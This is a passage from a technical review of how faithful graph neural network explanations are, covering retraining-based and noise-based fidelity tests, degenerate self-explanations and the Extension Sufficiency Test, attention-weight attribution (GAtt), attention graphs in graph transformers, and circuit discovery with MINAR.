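Some replies change how the test removes edges. Di Mauro and colleagues cite two measures, Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity, which randomise the evaluation or fine-tune it. If each trial removes only a random part of an explanation, the remaining graphs stay closer to those in training. But when two edges carry the same information, both can look unimportant, because removing only one leaves the other in place.

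### Retraining on cut graphs

Amara and colleagues instead make the cut graphs familiar. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, removes a share t of the highest-ranked edges from every training and test graph, fine-tunes the network on the cut training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the cut test graphs:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top share t

A high value means the network could not recover without those edges. Fine-tuning solved the problem in the example of the grids and houses, where removing the background edges first no longer reduced accuracy, while removing the shapes' own edges caused a sharp drop after the first 10%.

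The explainers Grad-CAM (another gradient-based method), Integrated Gradients and occlusion found less informative edges than random selection did. Agarwal and colleagues had already reported, using a different measure of faithfulness, that random edges performed as well as established explainers, and sometimes better.

But in GInX-Eval, random selection also did about as well as the annotated explanations on every dataset except one, so the test is a weak basis for ranking explainers. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges. Removing a few informative edges can cause much of the accuracy loss that removing all of them would, and a network can often still predict well from the edges that remain. On MUTAG, a set of molecules, the network still reached about 85% accuracy after fine-tuning with a random half of the edges removed.

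Retraining also changes the model under audit. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the original network uses only the first. If the test removes that edge, the network learns to use the second during fine-tuning, and its accuracy holds. The first edge then scores as unimportant, even though the original network relied on it. GInX-Eval therefore measures how useful edges are to a network that can adapt, as does the experiment in which Pan and colleagues trained a new decoder for every damaged graph. GInX-Eval also takes a lot of computation, and Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other measures, not for routine use.

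### Replacing messages with noise

A third reply is to keep the network fixed and change what replaces a message. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, point out that a mask both removes a message's information and shrinks the message. For example, multiplying the message (3, 4) by 0.5 gives (1.5, 2), which reduces its length from 5 to 2.5. They measured message lengths in GCN and GIN networks and found that the loss of length persisted or grew from layer to layer, even when the mask came from the correct explanation. They call this scale drift. Messages in later layers don't always shrink, because masking a message that was cancelling another can make a node's next message longer.

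Their alternative mixes the message m with a random vector ε of the same length:

√ρ · m + √(1 − ρ) · ε

At ρ = 1 the message is intact, and at ρ = 0 it is pure noise. With ρ = 0.5 and a noise vector of (−4, 3), the message (3, 4) becomes roughly (−0.7, 4.9), whose length is still 5. Other noise draws can change the length, but the average squared length stays the same.

In two tests on molecules, Luo and colleagues kept either the edges of the correct explanation or an equally sparse random selection, and compared masking with noise for the rest. The table gives the normalised drop in the original prediction:

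| Task | Edges kept | Drop with masking | Drop with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rings-Count | Correct | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Rings-Count | Random | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Rings-Max | Correct | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Rings-Max | Random | 0.48 | 0.13 |

Noise disturbs the network far less than masking does, and Luo and colleagues reasonably conclude that much of the disturbance comes from the mask itself. However, a fidelity test also has to separate good explanations from bad ones. With noise, the random edges preserved the prediction about as well as the correct ones. On Rings-Max, masking better separated the correct edges from the random ones.

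Noise also differs from the messages the network received in training, which did not point in random directions. And in a linear network, noise has the same effect on average as setting the message to zero. In the example with messages 1, 1 and 4, a random message of the same length as 4 is either 4 or −4. The node's value is then 2 or −0.67. The mean of these is 0.67, which is also the node's value when the message is set to zero. Noise can therefore give a different average result only where the network is non-linear.

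Luo and colleagues also use the noise to build an explainer. It learns how much of each message to restore, then scores each edge by how much restoring its message helps recover the prediction. Across eight benchmarks, its AUC for finding the annotated edges was on average 7.57% higher than the strongest competitor's. This is evidence that the explainer finds the parts of a molecule that chemists or dataset designers consider relevant. The result supports faithfulness only if the network also uses those parts.

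### Edges that matter only together

Removing one edge at a time can miss what several edges do together. In *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms attached. They argue that the group, which has a chemical meaning that its separate bonds lack, can contribute more than the sum of its edges' contributions.

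Whether single removals give too little or too much credit depends on how the network combines the edges. Suppose its score is 1 if it detects the group and 0 otherwise:

| Rule the network has learned | Remove either edge | Remove both | Keep only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either edge is enough | Score falls by 0 | Score falls by 1 | Score is 1 |
| Both edges are needed | Score falls by 1 | Score falls by 1 | Score is 0 |

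Under the first rule, removing one edge at a time gives both edges a score of zero, although together they determine the prediction. Under the second, each edge scores 1, so the scores add up to 2 although the total effect is 1. Removing the edges separately can tell these two rules apart, but it can't distinguish the first rule from a network that ignores both edges, or the second from a network that adds one point for each edge. To make those distinctions, the auditor also has to remove both edges together.

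A graph with many edges has too many combinations of them to test. Chen and colleagues' method, SeeExplainer, first divides the graph into groups around its best-connected nodes and splits them further where that gives denser groups. It then removes each group as a whole, along with each edge between groups, and keeps those whose effect exceeds the average for a single edge. This makes the search fast, but the groups depend only on the shape of the graph. Two distant edges that the network uses together will usually fall into different groups, in which case SeeExplainer never removes them as a pair. Relevance walks and Shapley interactions instead score combinations using the network's behaviour.

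### Auditing features across a dataset

All of these methods explain one prediction at a time, and most concern edges. A network can also rely on a misleading node feature, such as an author's name when it should classify papers by subject. GRAFT, by Sahoo and Mishra, looks for such features across a whole dataset. For each class, it selects ten nodes whose internal representations are as different from one another as possible. It applies Integrated Gradients to their input features, with a node whose features are all zero as the baseline, then averages the absolute scores to rank the features that matter most for that class.

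To test GRAFT, Sahoo and Mishra added an artificial feature to 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the other nodes, then trained new networks on the altered data. GRAFT ranked this feature among the top three for that class in all 11 combinations of dataset and network, and first in nine.

This shows that GRAFT can find a strong shortcut, but simply counting the most frequent features in each class would find it too, as Sahoo and Mishra acknowledge. A better test would add a feature that is frequent in one class but that the network ignores. Counting would still find this feature, whereas Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to a feature that doesn't affect the output.

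GRAFT doesn't always beat counting on fidelity either. On a network of computer-science authors, GRAFT's 20 best features per class preserved 0.903 of the model's accuracy, while the 20 most frequent preserved 0.924. On medical articles from PubMed, GRAFT led by 0.806 to 0.683.

The ranking also varies between networks trained from different random starting points. For one type of network on the CiteSeer citation data, two lists of 20 features shared only about four on average. This variation may not be a flaw in GRAFT, because networks with similar accuracy can learn to use different features. A stable list can also be a poor one. On a set of linked Wikipedia pages called Squirrel, the lists were identical for all the GIN networks, but those features preserved a score of only 0.20, the same as guessing one class for every page when there are five classes.

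## Can a network's built-in explanation be unrelated to what it uses?

GNNExplainer and similar methods examine a trained network from outside, so their scores can be wrong about it. Self-explainable GNNs produce the explanation as a step in the prediction itself. An extractor e reads the whole graph G and selects a subgraph, and a classifier g predicts the label from that subgraph alone:

ŷ = g( e(G) )

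The extractor gives every node or edge a score between 0 and 1. The explanation consists of those that score above a threshold, or a fixed share with the highest scores. Training adjusts the extractor and the classifier together.

This design does not by itself guarantee faithfulness, even though the classifier receives only the explanation subgraph. The extractor reads the whole graph before selecting that subgraph, so the selection can carry information about the parts left out. The guarantee of sufficiency described in the first section therefore holds only if the rest of the graph doesn't influence the selection.

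### An explanation that only signals the answer

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that the selection alone can encode the answer. In its example, every graph contains red and blue nodes joined at random, plus one green node and one violet node without edges. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Because the green and violet nodes appear in every graph, they contain no information about the label.

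Suppose the extractor counts the red and blue nodes, then selects the green node if there are at least as many red nodes as blue, and the violet node otherwise. The classifier answers "red" when it receives the green node and "blue" when it receives the violet one. Every prediction is correct, but no explanation contains a red or blue node. For a graph with six red and four blue nodes, a user would see only the green node and might conclude that it determined the answer. Azzolin and colleagues call such explanations degenerate.

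Training can favour this solution because it rewards small explanations. The loss for SMGNN, one of the self-explainable designs, is

loss = prediction error + λ₁ · (sum of node scores / number of nodes) + λ₂ · (entropy of the scores)

The entropy term is zero when every score is 0 or 1. The graph with six red and four blue nodes has 12 nodes, so selecting only the green node adds λ₁/12 to the loss. Selecting the six red nodes would be a better explanation, but it adds 6λ₁/12. Either selection can give a perfect prediction, and no explanation with at least one node adds less to the loss than the green node does.

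Azzolin and colleagues prove that solutions of this kind reach the lowest possible expected loss for five designs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. The proof assumes that the graph fully determines the label and that every graph contains a separate node to signal each class. It also assumes that the extractor marks each node as selected or not, and selects at least one. A second theorem covers signals that can be larger subgraphs and can differ from graph to graph. Their loss is no higher than that of the correct explanation, provided the correct explanation is at least as large as the largest signal.

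Both theorems show that a degenerate solution exists, but not that training will find it. The signals are also arbitrary, since a second network could show violet for a red majority and green for a blue one and be just as accurate.

An earlier paper, *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, proves that, under idealised assumptions, these losses favour the smallest subgraph that the classifier gives the same label as the whole graph. This preference does no harm when the label depends on whether the graph contains a particular shape, such as a ring, because the smallest subgraph is then the shape itself. For other tasks, the smallest subgraph can reveal little. One classifier might check whether a graph has any edge, and another whether every node has one. For any graph that passes both checks, a single edge is a smallest explanation for both classifiers, so it does not show which check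 a classifier uses.

The result about shapes assumes that the classifier applies the true rule to every graph, including the explanation, but the classifier in the colour example doesn't. A violet node on its own is a graph without a blue majority, so the true rule gives "red", but the classifier outputs "blue". Because training adjusts the extractor and classifier together, it can produce a shared code that has nothing to do with the rule.

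### Which tests detect it?

The table shows what common tests would find for the green node in the graph with six red and four blue nodes:

| Change to the graph | Effect on the prediction | Conclusion from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the green node | With no red or blue nodes, the counts are equal, so the answer is still "red" | Sufficient |
| Remove the green node | The extractor cannot give its signal, so the classifier is undecided | Necessary |
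| Remove edges at random | The counts stay the same, and so does the answer | Sufficient |
| Replace everything else with the rest of another "red" graph | Red nodes are still at least as numerous | Sufficient |
| Remove three red nodes | Blue nodes now outnumber red ones, so the answer becomes "blue" | Not sufficient |

The second row shows why necessity tests are unsuitable here. The classifier depends on the green node, as it would on any signal, but the node is not the reason for the answer. Requiring sufficiency as well doesn't help, since the green node passes both tests.

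Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which keeps the explanation R and considers every graph G′ that contains R and lies within the original graph G:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( prediction on G, prediction on G′ )

Here d measures the difference between two predictions. An explanation is sufficient in this sense only if the answer stays the same whichever parts of the rest of the graph are removed. EST takes the largest change instead of the average because averaging over many harmless removals could hide one that matters.

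A graph of ordinary size has too many subgraphs to try them all. The published procedure keeps each node outside the explanation with probability 1/2, then does the same for each remaining edge outside the explanation. It repeats this a fixed number of times and returns the largest change.

### A benchmark of explanations known to be false

Anyone who controls the training can also plant degenerate explanations, usually with little effect on accuracy. Azzolin and colleagues used networks with planted explanations as a benchmark, because an auditor should reject nearly all of those explanations. They allowed up to 50 changes per graph. An explanation failed the sufficiency test if any change altered the prediction or left the network very uncertain, and it failed the necessity test if any change left the prediction the same.

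The benchmark includes the coloured graphs, handwritten digits, molecules from the Mutagenicity data (which the paper calls MUTAG), and short texts with a comma and a full stop added to each. The table gives the percentage of explanations that each test rejected, as a range across three kinds of network:

| Test | Coloured graphs | Digits | MUTAG | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the explanation (fid₋) | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
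| Remove the explanation (fid₊) | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Swap in the rest of another graph | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

On MUTAG, removing the explanation changed the prediction in nearly every case, so fid₊ accepted about 95% of the false explanations as necessary. The swap test rejected slightly more of them than EST did, but that may be because it rejects too many explanations in general. When Azzolin and colleagues tested explanations constructed to be sufficient, such as all the red nodes in a graph with a red majority, the swap test rejected 35% to 93% of them, while EST rejected at most 7%.

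That check covered only the coloured graphs and the digits, where the features needed for the task are known. There is no equivalent figure for MUTAG, so the 94% to 97% doesn't show how many good explanations EST would also reject for molecules. It could reject many, because it cuts molecules into fragments unlike anything in training, and one strange result among 50 is enough for a rejection. Azzolin and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen and prefer a test that wrongly rejects some faithful explanations to one that accepts false ones.

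On the coloured graphs, the main limit is probably the random sampling. Suppose a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes, and each node is kept with a probability of one half. Blue nodes outnumber red ones in about 1.8% of samples, so the chance of at least one such reversal in 50 samples is about 59%. With 70 red and 30 blue nodes, a reversal occurs in about 0.0016% of samples, so 50 samples will almost never include one. Yet removing 41 of the red nodes would reverse the majority, so the explanation fails EST as defined even though it passes the sampled version.

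The effect of taking more samples fits this account. For GSAT on the coloured graphs, the share that EST rejected rose steadily to about 65%, while the other tests did not improve or levelled off at about 17%. Removing nodes one colour at a time should work much better than removing them at random, though an auditor of real data may not know which groups of nodes to try. The texts may have a similar problem, since a strongly positive sentence can remain positive after losing half its words. Azzolin and colleagues did not report the effect of more samples there.

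EST also accepts explanations that contain too much. If the explanation is the whole graph, there is nothing left to remove, and the score is perfect.

### Degenerate explanations in ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three kinds of network with their usual losses and no planted explanations, choosing settings that encourage small explanations. Ten combinations of network and dataset learned their task. The table shows nine of them, with a description based on examples that the authors inspected:

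| Data | Network | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0 | 70.2 | Green and violet nodes |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background pixels |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6 | 64.5 | Single atoms |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9 | 75.2 | Single atoms |
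| Texts | DIR | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and common words |
| Texts | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |
| Texts | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole graph |

The coloured graphs are the clearest evidence, because green and violet nodes alone cannot produce 98% accuracy. The problem also affects DIR, which is not one of the five designs in the theorem. But the type of network doesn't determine the outcome, because SMGNN selected emotional words in the texts, as a person would expect, but background pixels in the digits.

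The clearest failures came from networks with settings that strongly favoured small explanations. On the coloured graphs, Azzolin and colleagues reduced the share of nodes that DIR selects from 50% to 1%. On the digits, they made both of SMGNN's penalties a hundred times larger than in their standard training. These results show that degenerate explanations can arise unintentionally, but they are weaker evidence of how often this happens with typical settings.

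EST rejected 59.3% of GSAT's explanations on the coloured graphs, the tenth combination, even though GSAT kept its standard settings. These explanations are not necessarily all degenerate, because EST also rejects an explanation that leaves out only part of what the network uses.

### Faithfulness scores are not interchangeable

The tests in the benchmark disagree because each one allows different changes to the graph. The green node, for example, looks perfectly sufficient when a test removes only edges, but not when a test removes red nodes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, prove that for some networks and graphs, an explanation can have the best possible score under one set of changes and the worst under another. A faithfulness score therefore means little without a statement of which changes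 the test allowed and how it measured their effect.

The network that scores best can also depend on how the test changes the graphs. The 2025 paper scored the sufficiency of explanations from three networks on a synthetic dataset. LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, but GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82 when the test only removed edges. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the reversal is weaker evidence than the proof.

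Some necessity scores also fail to penalise explanations for including irrelevant edges. Suppose only one edge in an explanation matters to the prediction. The score fid₊ removes the whole explanation, so it gives the same result whether the explanation contains that edge alone or with 99 irrelevant ones. A randomised version removes each edge with a fixed probability, so the chance of removing the important edge is also the same in both cases.

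Azzolin and colleagues fix this by removing a set number of edges, based on the average size of the graphs in the dataset. Removing one edge is certain to remove the important edge from a one-edge explanation, but has only a 1% chance of doing so when the explanation has 100 edges. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from the top 30% to the top 90% of edges, the new score fell from 54 to 34, while the randomised score rose from 18 to 21.

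The improved score still cannot reliably detect degenerate explanations. In the 2026 benchmark, it rejected 44% to 57% of the false explanations on the digits and MUTAG. It could not be used on the coloured graphs or the texts, because their explanations were made of isolated nodes and so had no edges to remove.

The 2025 paper also argues that perfect faithfulness isn't always a useful goal. In an ordinary GNN whose updates never map different inputs to the same output, every node within reach can influence the prediction. The paper proves that a perfectly faithful explanation of such a network is uninformative. Self-explainable networks can avoid this result because they separate the selection from the prediction, but that separation also makes the green and violet code possible.

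### Running the network on its own explanation

An auditor can also feed the explanation back into the network and check whether the extractor selects the same parts again. This test needs no outside judgement about which parts of the graph matter. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that the extractor often selects different parts. In the four designs they studied (GAT, CAL, SMGNN and GSAT), some edges lose their high scores on the second run and others gain them.

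They trace the change to message passing. The extractor scores an edge using the states of its two nodes, and those states depend on messages from the surrounding graph. On the second run, the first set of scores weakens many of those messages, which changes the nodes' states and therefore the edge scores.

On data with annotated explanations, most unstable edges are annotated as unimportant. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a stable high or low signal for some edges from the features of the nodes themselves, and that the scores of other edges depend mainly on their surroundings. In support, they found that the scores of unimportant edges tended to change more where neighbouring edges' scores had also changed.

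As the penalty on large explanations increased, the important edges became sensitive to their surroundings too. At the highest penalty, accuracy fell from over 95% to 81%. This is consistent with the hypothesis, but a correlation between neighbouring scores doesn't show that the network has separate groups of edges with and without signals.

They use the instability to correct the explanation. If an edge scores m₁ on the first run and m₂ on the second, its corrected score is

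m̃ = max( 0, (1 − η · |m₁ − m₂|) · m₁ )

where η sets the strength of the correction. With η = 1, an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.3 drops to 0.4, while one that scores 0.7 both times stays at 0.7. The second edge now ranks above the first.

The correction made explanations more plausible, improving their agreement with the annotated edges in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four designs. The gains reached 3.9 percentage points of AUC, and the correction added only 4% to 6% to the computation. The evidence that it makes explanations more faithful is mixed. On Mutagenicity, for example, the fid₋ score for GAT rose from 0.37% to 1.22% (lower is better).

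A degenerate explanation can also be perfectly consistent, meaning that the extractor returns the same explanation when run on it again. If the extractor in the colour example receives only the green node, it finds equal numbers of red and blue nodes (zero of each) and selects the green node again. If it also had a rule to return any node it receives alone, it would reproduce the violet explanations too. Checking whether an explanation changes on a second run can therefore reveal scores that depend on their surroundings, but it cannot show that the explanation contains the reason for the prediction.

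Comparing separately trained networks might reveal more, because each can learn a different code. If one shows green for a red majority and another shows violet, neither colour can be the reason for the prediction. Explanation Ensemble, a correction method, already looks for edges whose scores differ between networks. According to Tai and colleagues, using five networks adds about 400% to the computation. Agreement between networks would still be weak evidence that their explanations are faithful, since two networks could learn the same code by chance.

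### Declaring the mechanism in advance

All these tests are meant to reveal what a trained extractor is doing. Another approach is to restrict what the model can learn so that each part has a known role. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* takes a partial step toward this by adding a second channel that learns a readable rule about node features. In the colour example, the rule could be that blue nodes must outnumber red ones, while the subgraph would explain tasks that depend on shape. On three synthetic and five real datasets, the combined networks matched or outperformed ordinary self-explainable GNNs.

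*A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes much further by having designers specify most of the mechanism before training. Its model, SD-GWM, forecasts how each node's state changes over time. One part describes how a node would change by itself, and another describes how its neighbours affect it. Both can be rules, differential equations or existing simulators, and training may adjust only the parameters that the designers select. An optional learned part corrects the remaining error, within a fixed limit. A final step moves the result to a permitted state, for instance one that conserves water.

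Suppose a stretch of river would lose 2 units of water in an hour and receives 5 from upstream. If the learned part of the model outputs a correction of 3 but the limit is 0.5, the model reduces the correction to at most 0.5. The model records each contribution, so an auditor can see that upstream inflow added 5 and the learned correction added no more than 0.5. To find the source of an error, the auditor repairs one part at a time and compares how much each repair helps. Wang and colleagues report that this method ranked the faulty part first every time in their tests.

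Declaring the mechanism does not necessarily make forecasts worse. Wang and colleagues compared 90-minute forecasts for five measuring stations in the Potomac River basin. Over 254 days that included extreme floods, SD-GWM's error was 108 cubic feet per second, compared with 892 to 3,007 for the neural networks and a forecast of unchanged flow. Over a calm period of 29 days, the forecast of unchanged flow did as well as SD-GWM or slightly better. The result comes from a single river basin, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the model is more accurate in general.

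SD-GWM requires someone to know the form of the mechanism in advance. It can calibrate the strength of a declared influence, but it cannot learn the form of an unknown one from data, and its auditing method doesn't work on a network that is free to learn its own interactions. The record is also wrong if the declaration is wrong. If a designer connects two stretches of river that exchange no water, the model will still output a precise figure for how much each contributed to the other. Declaring the mechanism in advance is reasonable for a river, where hydrologists already know which way the water flows, but not for a system whose interactions researchers hope to discover.

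## Do attention weights and circuits show how information moves along edges?

An attention-based GNN assigns weights to its edges as part of making a prediction, so an auditor can read those weights without a separate explainer. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that researchers who use these weights as explanations mostly just average them over the network's layers.

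In the graph attention network (GAT), the best-known design, node i computes a coefficient for each neighbour j:

c_ij = LeakyReLU( a · [W h_i, W h_j] )

Here h_i is the node's state, and training sets the matrix W and the vector a. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones. Softmax turns the coefficients into weights that add up to 1, and the layer takes a weighted sum:

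α_ij = exp(c_ij) / Σ_k exp(c_ik)

h_i′ = Σ_j α_ij W h_j

Each node also counts as its own neighbour. Coefficients of 2, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

In GAT, the order of these weights depends only on the senders. Multiplying by the learned vector a gives the sum of a receiver term and a sender term, and the receiver term is the same for all of a node's neighbours. LeakyReLU preserves order, so two nodes with the same neighbours have the same ranking of those neighbours. GATv2, a later version, multiplies by a after the LeakyReLU, which lets the ranking differ between receivers.

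### One edge, several routes

Suppose three nodes form a line, A–B–C, and a two-layer network makes a prediction for A. Its attention weights are:

| Receiver | Sender | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| A | B | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| B | A | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| B | B | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| B | C | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The edge from B to A affects the prediction twice. In layer 2, it passes B's updated state to A with a weight of 0.25. In layer 1, it passes B's original state to A with a weight of 0.9, and A keeps 0.75 of the result in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. The two weights add up to 0.925.

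The edge from C to B affects A only through layer 1, after which B passes its state to A, so the edge's total is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Its weight of 0.9 in layer 2 affects B's final state but not A's. Averaging the layers would include that weight and score the edge from C at 0.7, higher than the 0.575 for the edge from B.

GAtt, the method that Shin and colleagues propose, carries out this calculation for any number of layers. The score of the edge from j to i, for a prediction about node v, is

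GAtt(j → i) = Σ_m P_m(i → v) · α_ij^(m)

where α_ij^(m) is the edge's weight in layer m, and P_m(i → v) is the attention from i to v through the later layers, multiplied along each path and added up over all paths. These paths form a computation tree, with v at the root and each node's neighbours as its branches. GAtt needs no training and has no settings to choose.

### Does lowering the attention change the prediction?

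To test whether GAtt is faithful, Shin and colleagues selected 100 nodes from each of seven datasets of linked papers or web pages. For every edge that could influence a node, they set the edge's coefficient to zero before the softmax and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Intervening before the softmax keeps the weights adding up to 1, as they do in training. The table gives the correlation between each edge's score and the fall in probability, as a range across datasets and networks of two or three layers:

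| Edge score | GAT | GATv2 |
|---|---|---|
| GAtt | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.27 |
| Average over layers | 0.05 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| Random | −0.08 to 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.04 |

For GAT, following the paths gives a much better score than averaging, but neither score predicts the effect well for GATv2. Shin and colleagues think GAT's weights are more predictive because its ranking of senders is fixed.

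They put more emphasis on how well the scores identify edges that change the predicted class. On this measure, GAtt's AUC was at least 0.87 for GAT and between 0.64 and 1.00 for GATv2. But random scores, which should get an AUC of about 0.5, got between 0.13 and 0.76 on GATv2. This suggests that very few edges changed the class in some of the tests, which makes the AUC unreliable there.

A high correlation can also occur with a poor ranking. On Arxiv, the largest dataset, GAtt's correlation for a two-layer GAT was 0.78, but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.26. GAtt probably found the few edges with large effects but put many of the others in the wrong order.

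The test doesn't always weaken an edge, because it sets the edge's coefficient to zero, which still produces a positive weight. Setting the first of a node's three coefficients to zero lowers its weight from 0.79 to 0.33 if the coefficients are 2, 0 and 0, but raises it from 0.06 to 0.33 if they are −2, 0 and 0. LeakyReLU keeps negative coefficients close to zero in GAT, but nothing in GATv2 does this, which may be another reason its correlations are weak. If an edge's coefficient is already zero, the test shows no effect, however much the prediction depends on that edge.

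The test may favour GAtt because it also intervenes on attention, the quantity that GAtt adds up. Di Mauro and colleagues found that explanations usually score best when the test removes edges in the way the explanation assumes. In this test, Shin and colleagues compared GAtt only with other ways of combining attention and with random scores.

GAtt was compared with seven other explainers on synthetic data, including a task where each node's label is its distance from the nearest infected node. The correct explanation is the path between those two nodes. On a three-layer GAT, GAtt's AUC for finding the path was 0.998, compared with 0.947 for the best of the other explainers and 0.879 for averaging. On GATv2, GAtt's AUC was only 0.863, although GATv2 predicted the labels more accurately than GAT (99.9% against 92.7%). GATv2 presumably uses the path at least as well, but its attention shows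 the path less clearly.

### What the weights leave out

An attention weight scales the vector a node receives from a neighbour but doesn't show what the vector contains. Suppose two neighbours have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and send values of 0.1 and 10. Their contributions are 0.09 and 1, so the neighbour with the lower weight contributes about 11 times as much. GITIII-scale, the tumour model, avoids this problem by multiplying each weight by the value it applies to.

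If two neighbours send identical vectors, moving attention from one to the other changes nothing, so different weights can give the same prediction. Jain and Wallace raised this as one objection to treating attention as an explanation in language processing. They also found that attention often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the criteria, and suggested comparing a model's performance with that of one whose attention is uniform. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) summarises the dispute. The uniform-attention control is also useful for GNNs, because if a network with equal weights predicts just as well, the learned weights are not needed to explain its accuracy.

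Large weights can still mark influential neighbours. *Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* (2026) tests a model that learns a weight for each neighbour in a hypergraph, where one edge can join more than two nodes. On one dataset, removing the neighbour with the largest weight lowered the predicted probability 12.2 times as much as removing a random neighbour. Removing ten neighbours instead of one reduced this ratio to 3.0, and the effect was weaker on another dataset.

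Another objection is that attention weights are unstable. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Interpretation for Graph Neural Networks*, attached extra edges and neighbours to a small number of nodes. On a dataset of Amazon products, this reduced GAT's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.82 to 0.24. Deleting the edges with the least attention then increased the share of correct predictions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the weights had lost all value as an explanation.

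This conclusion goes too far, because the network's predictions had also changed, and a faithful explanation should usually change when the predictions do. The deletions may also have improved accuracy by removing some of the added edges. Hu and colleagues trained a replacement attention mechanism to keep its largest weights and its predictions stable, which raised the F1 score on the altered graph to 0.86. This makes the network more robust, but it doesn't show that the original network's attention was unfaithful.

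### Attention between every pair of nodes

A graph transformer can compute attention between all pairs of nodes, including those that share no edge. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, combine its weights into a single table of how much each node receives from every other. A transformer layer often has several heads, which compute separate sets of weights in parallel. El and colleagues average the heads and then multiply the layers' matrices:

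A_total = A₂ A₁

For node A in the example above, this gives 0.125 from A itself, 0.75 from B and 0.125 from C. GAtt scores the edges that information passes through. An attention graph instead records where the information started, so it has an entry from C to A even though they share no edge.

El and colleagues trained small transformers to classify nodes in seven datasets. They kept the strongest links in each attention graph, about as many as the input graph has edges, and compared them with those edges. They measured the match with an F1 score, which combines the share of kept links that are real edges with the share of real edges recovered. Transformers with unrestricted attention scored below 4% on every dataset, so they evidently did not reconstruct the input graph. On the Cora citation network, a transformer with one layer and one head scored 0.13%, while a random graph with the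 same number of edges would score about 0.14%.

A second kind of transformer adds a bonus to the attention between nodes that are close together in the graph. Its scores ranged from 28% to 86%, but much of this agreement is built in because the bonus is based on the input graph.

The two kinds also had different patterns of attention. With the bonus, nodes attended strongly to themselves, especially in two-layer transformers. With unrestricted attention, a few "reference nodes" received a lot of attention from all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the first kind relies on each node's own features and the second compares every node with the reference nodes. They report that the two strategies reach similar accuracy on graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. The table gives the accuracies for transformers with two layers and two heads:

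| Data | Nodes | With distance bonus | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Chameleon | 2,277 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Squirrel | 5,201 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Cornell | 183 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Texas | 183 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

All of these graphs except Cora are of that type, but the accuracies are close only on the last three. Those three graphs are small, so each test used at most about 75 nodes, and the results varied considerably between runs. As with the messages in the force experiments, networks with similar accuracy had different attention patterns.

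The evidence that the transformers follow different strategies is weaker, because it comes from the attention patterns alone. If every node gives a reference node the same share of attention, they all receive the same vector from it, which can't help tell them apart. A direct test would block attention to the reference nodes and measure the change in the predictions. The self-attention may also come partly from the design. The bonus is one divided by the distance between two nodes, so the published formula doesn't define it between a node and itself, where the distance is zero.

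El and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the matrices may miss the effect of non-linear functions between layers. The product also leaves out each node's previous state, which each layer adds to what the node receives. If the transformer in the example added these states and passed all vectors on unchanged, C's share of A's final state would be about 3% instead of 12.5%.

### Finding the circuit that does the work

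Attention weights measure how much information passes along an edge. To find out what the network computes from that information, an auditor has to examine the individual neurons inside the message function and the node update. A circuit is a small set of connections between neurons that performs a task. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) adapted methods for finding circuits in language models to GNNs. Because a GNN uses the same neurons at every node, the circuit describes a general procedure and doesn't show which edges of a particular graph matter.

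Removing connections one at a time, as occlusion does with edges, would require a separate run for each. MINAR instead uses an approximation called attribution patching. It runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but altered features, then scores the connection from neuron i to neuron j as

score(i → j) = (z_i′ − z_i) · ∂L/∂ψ_j

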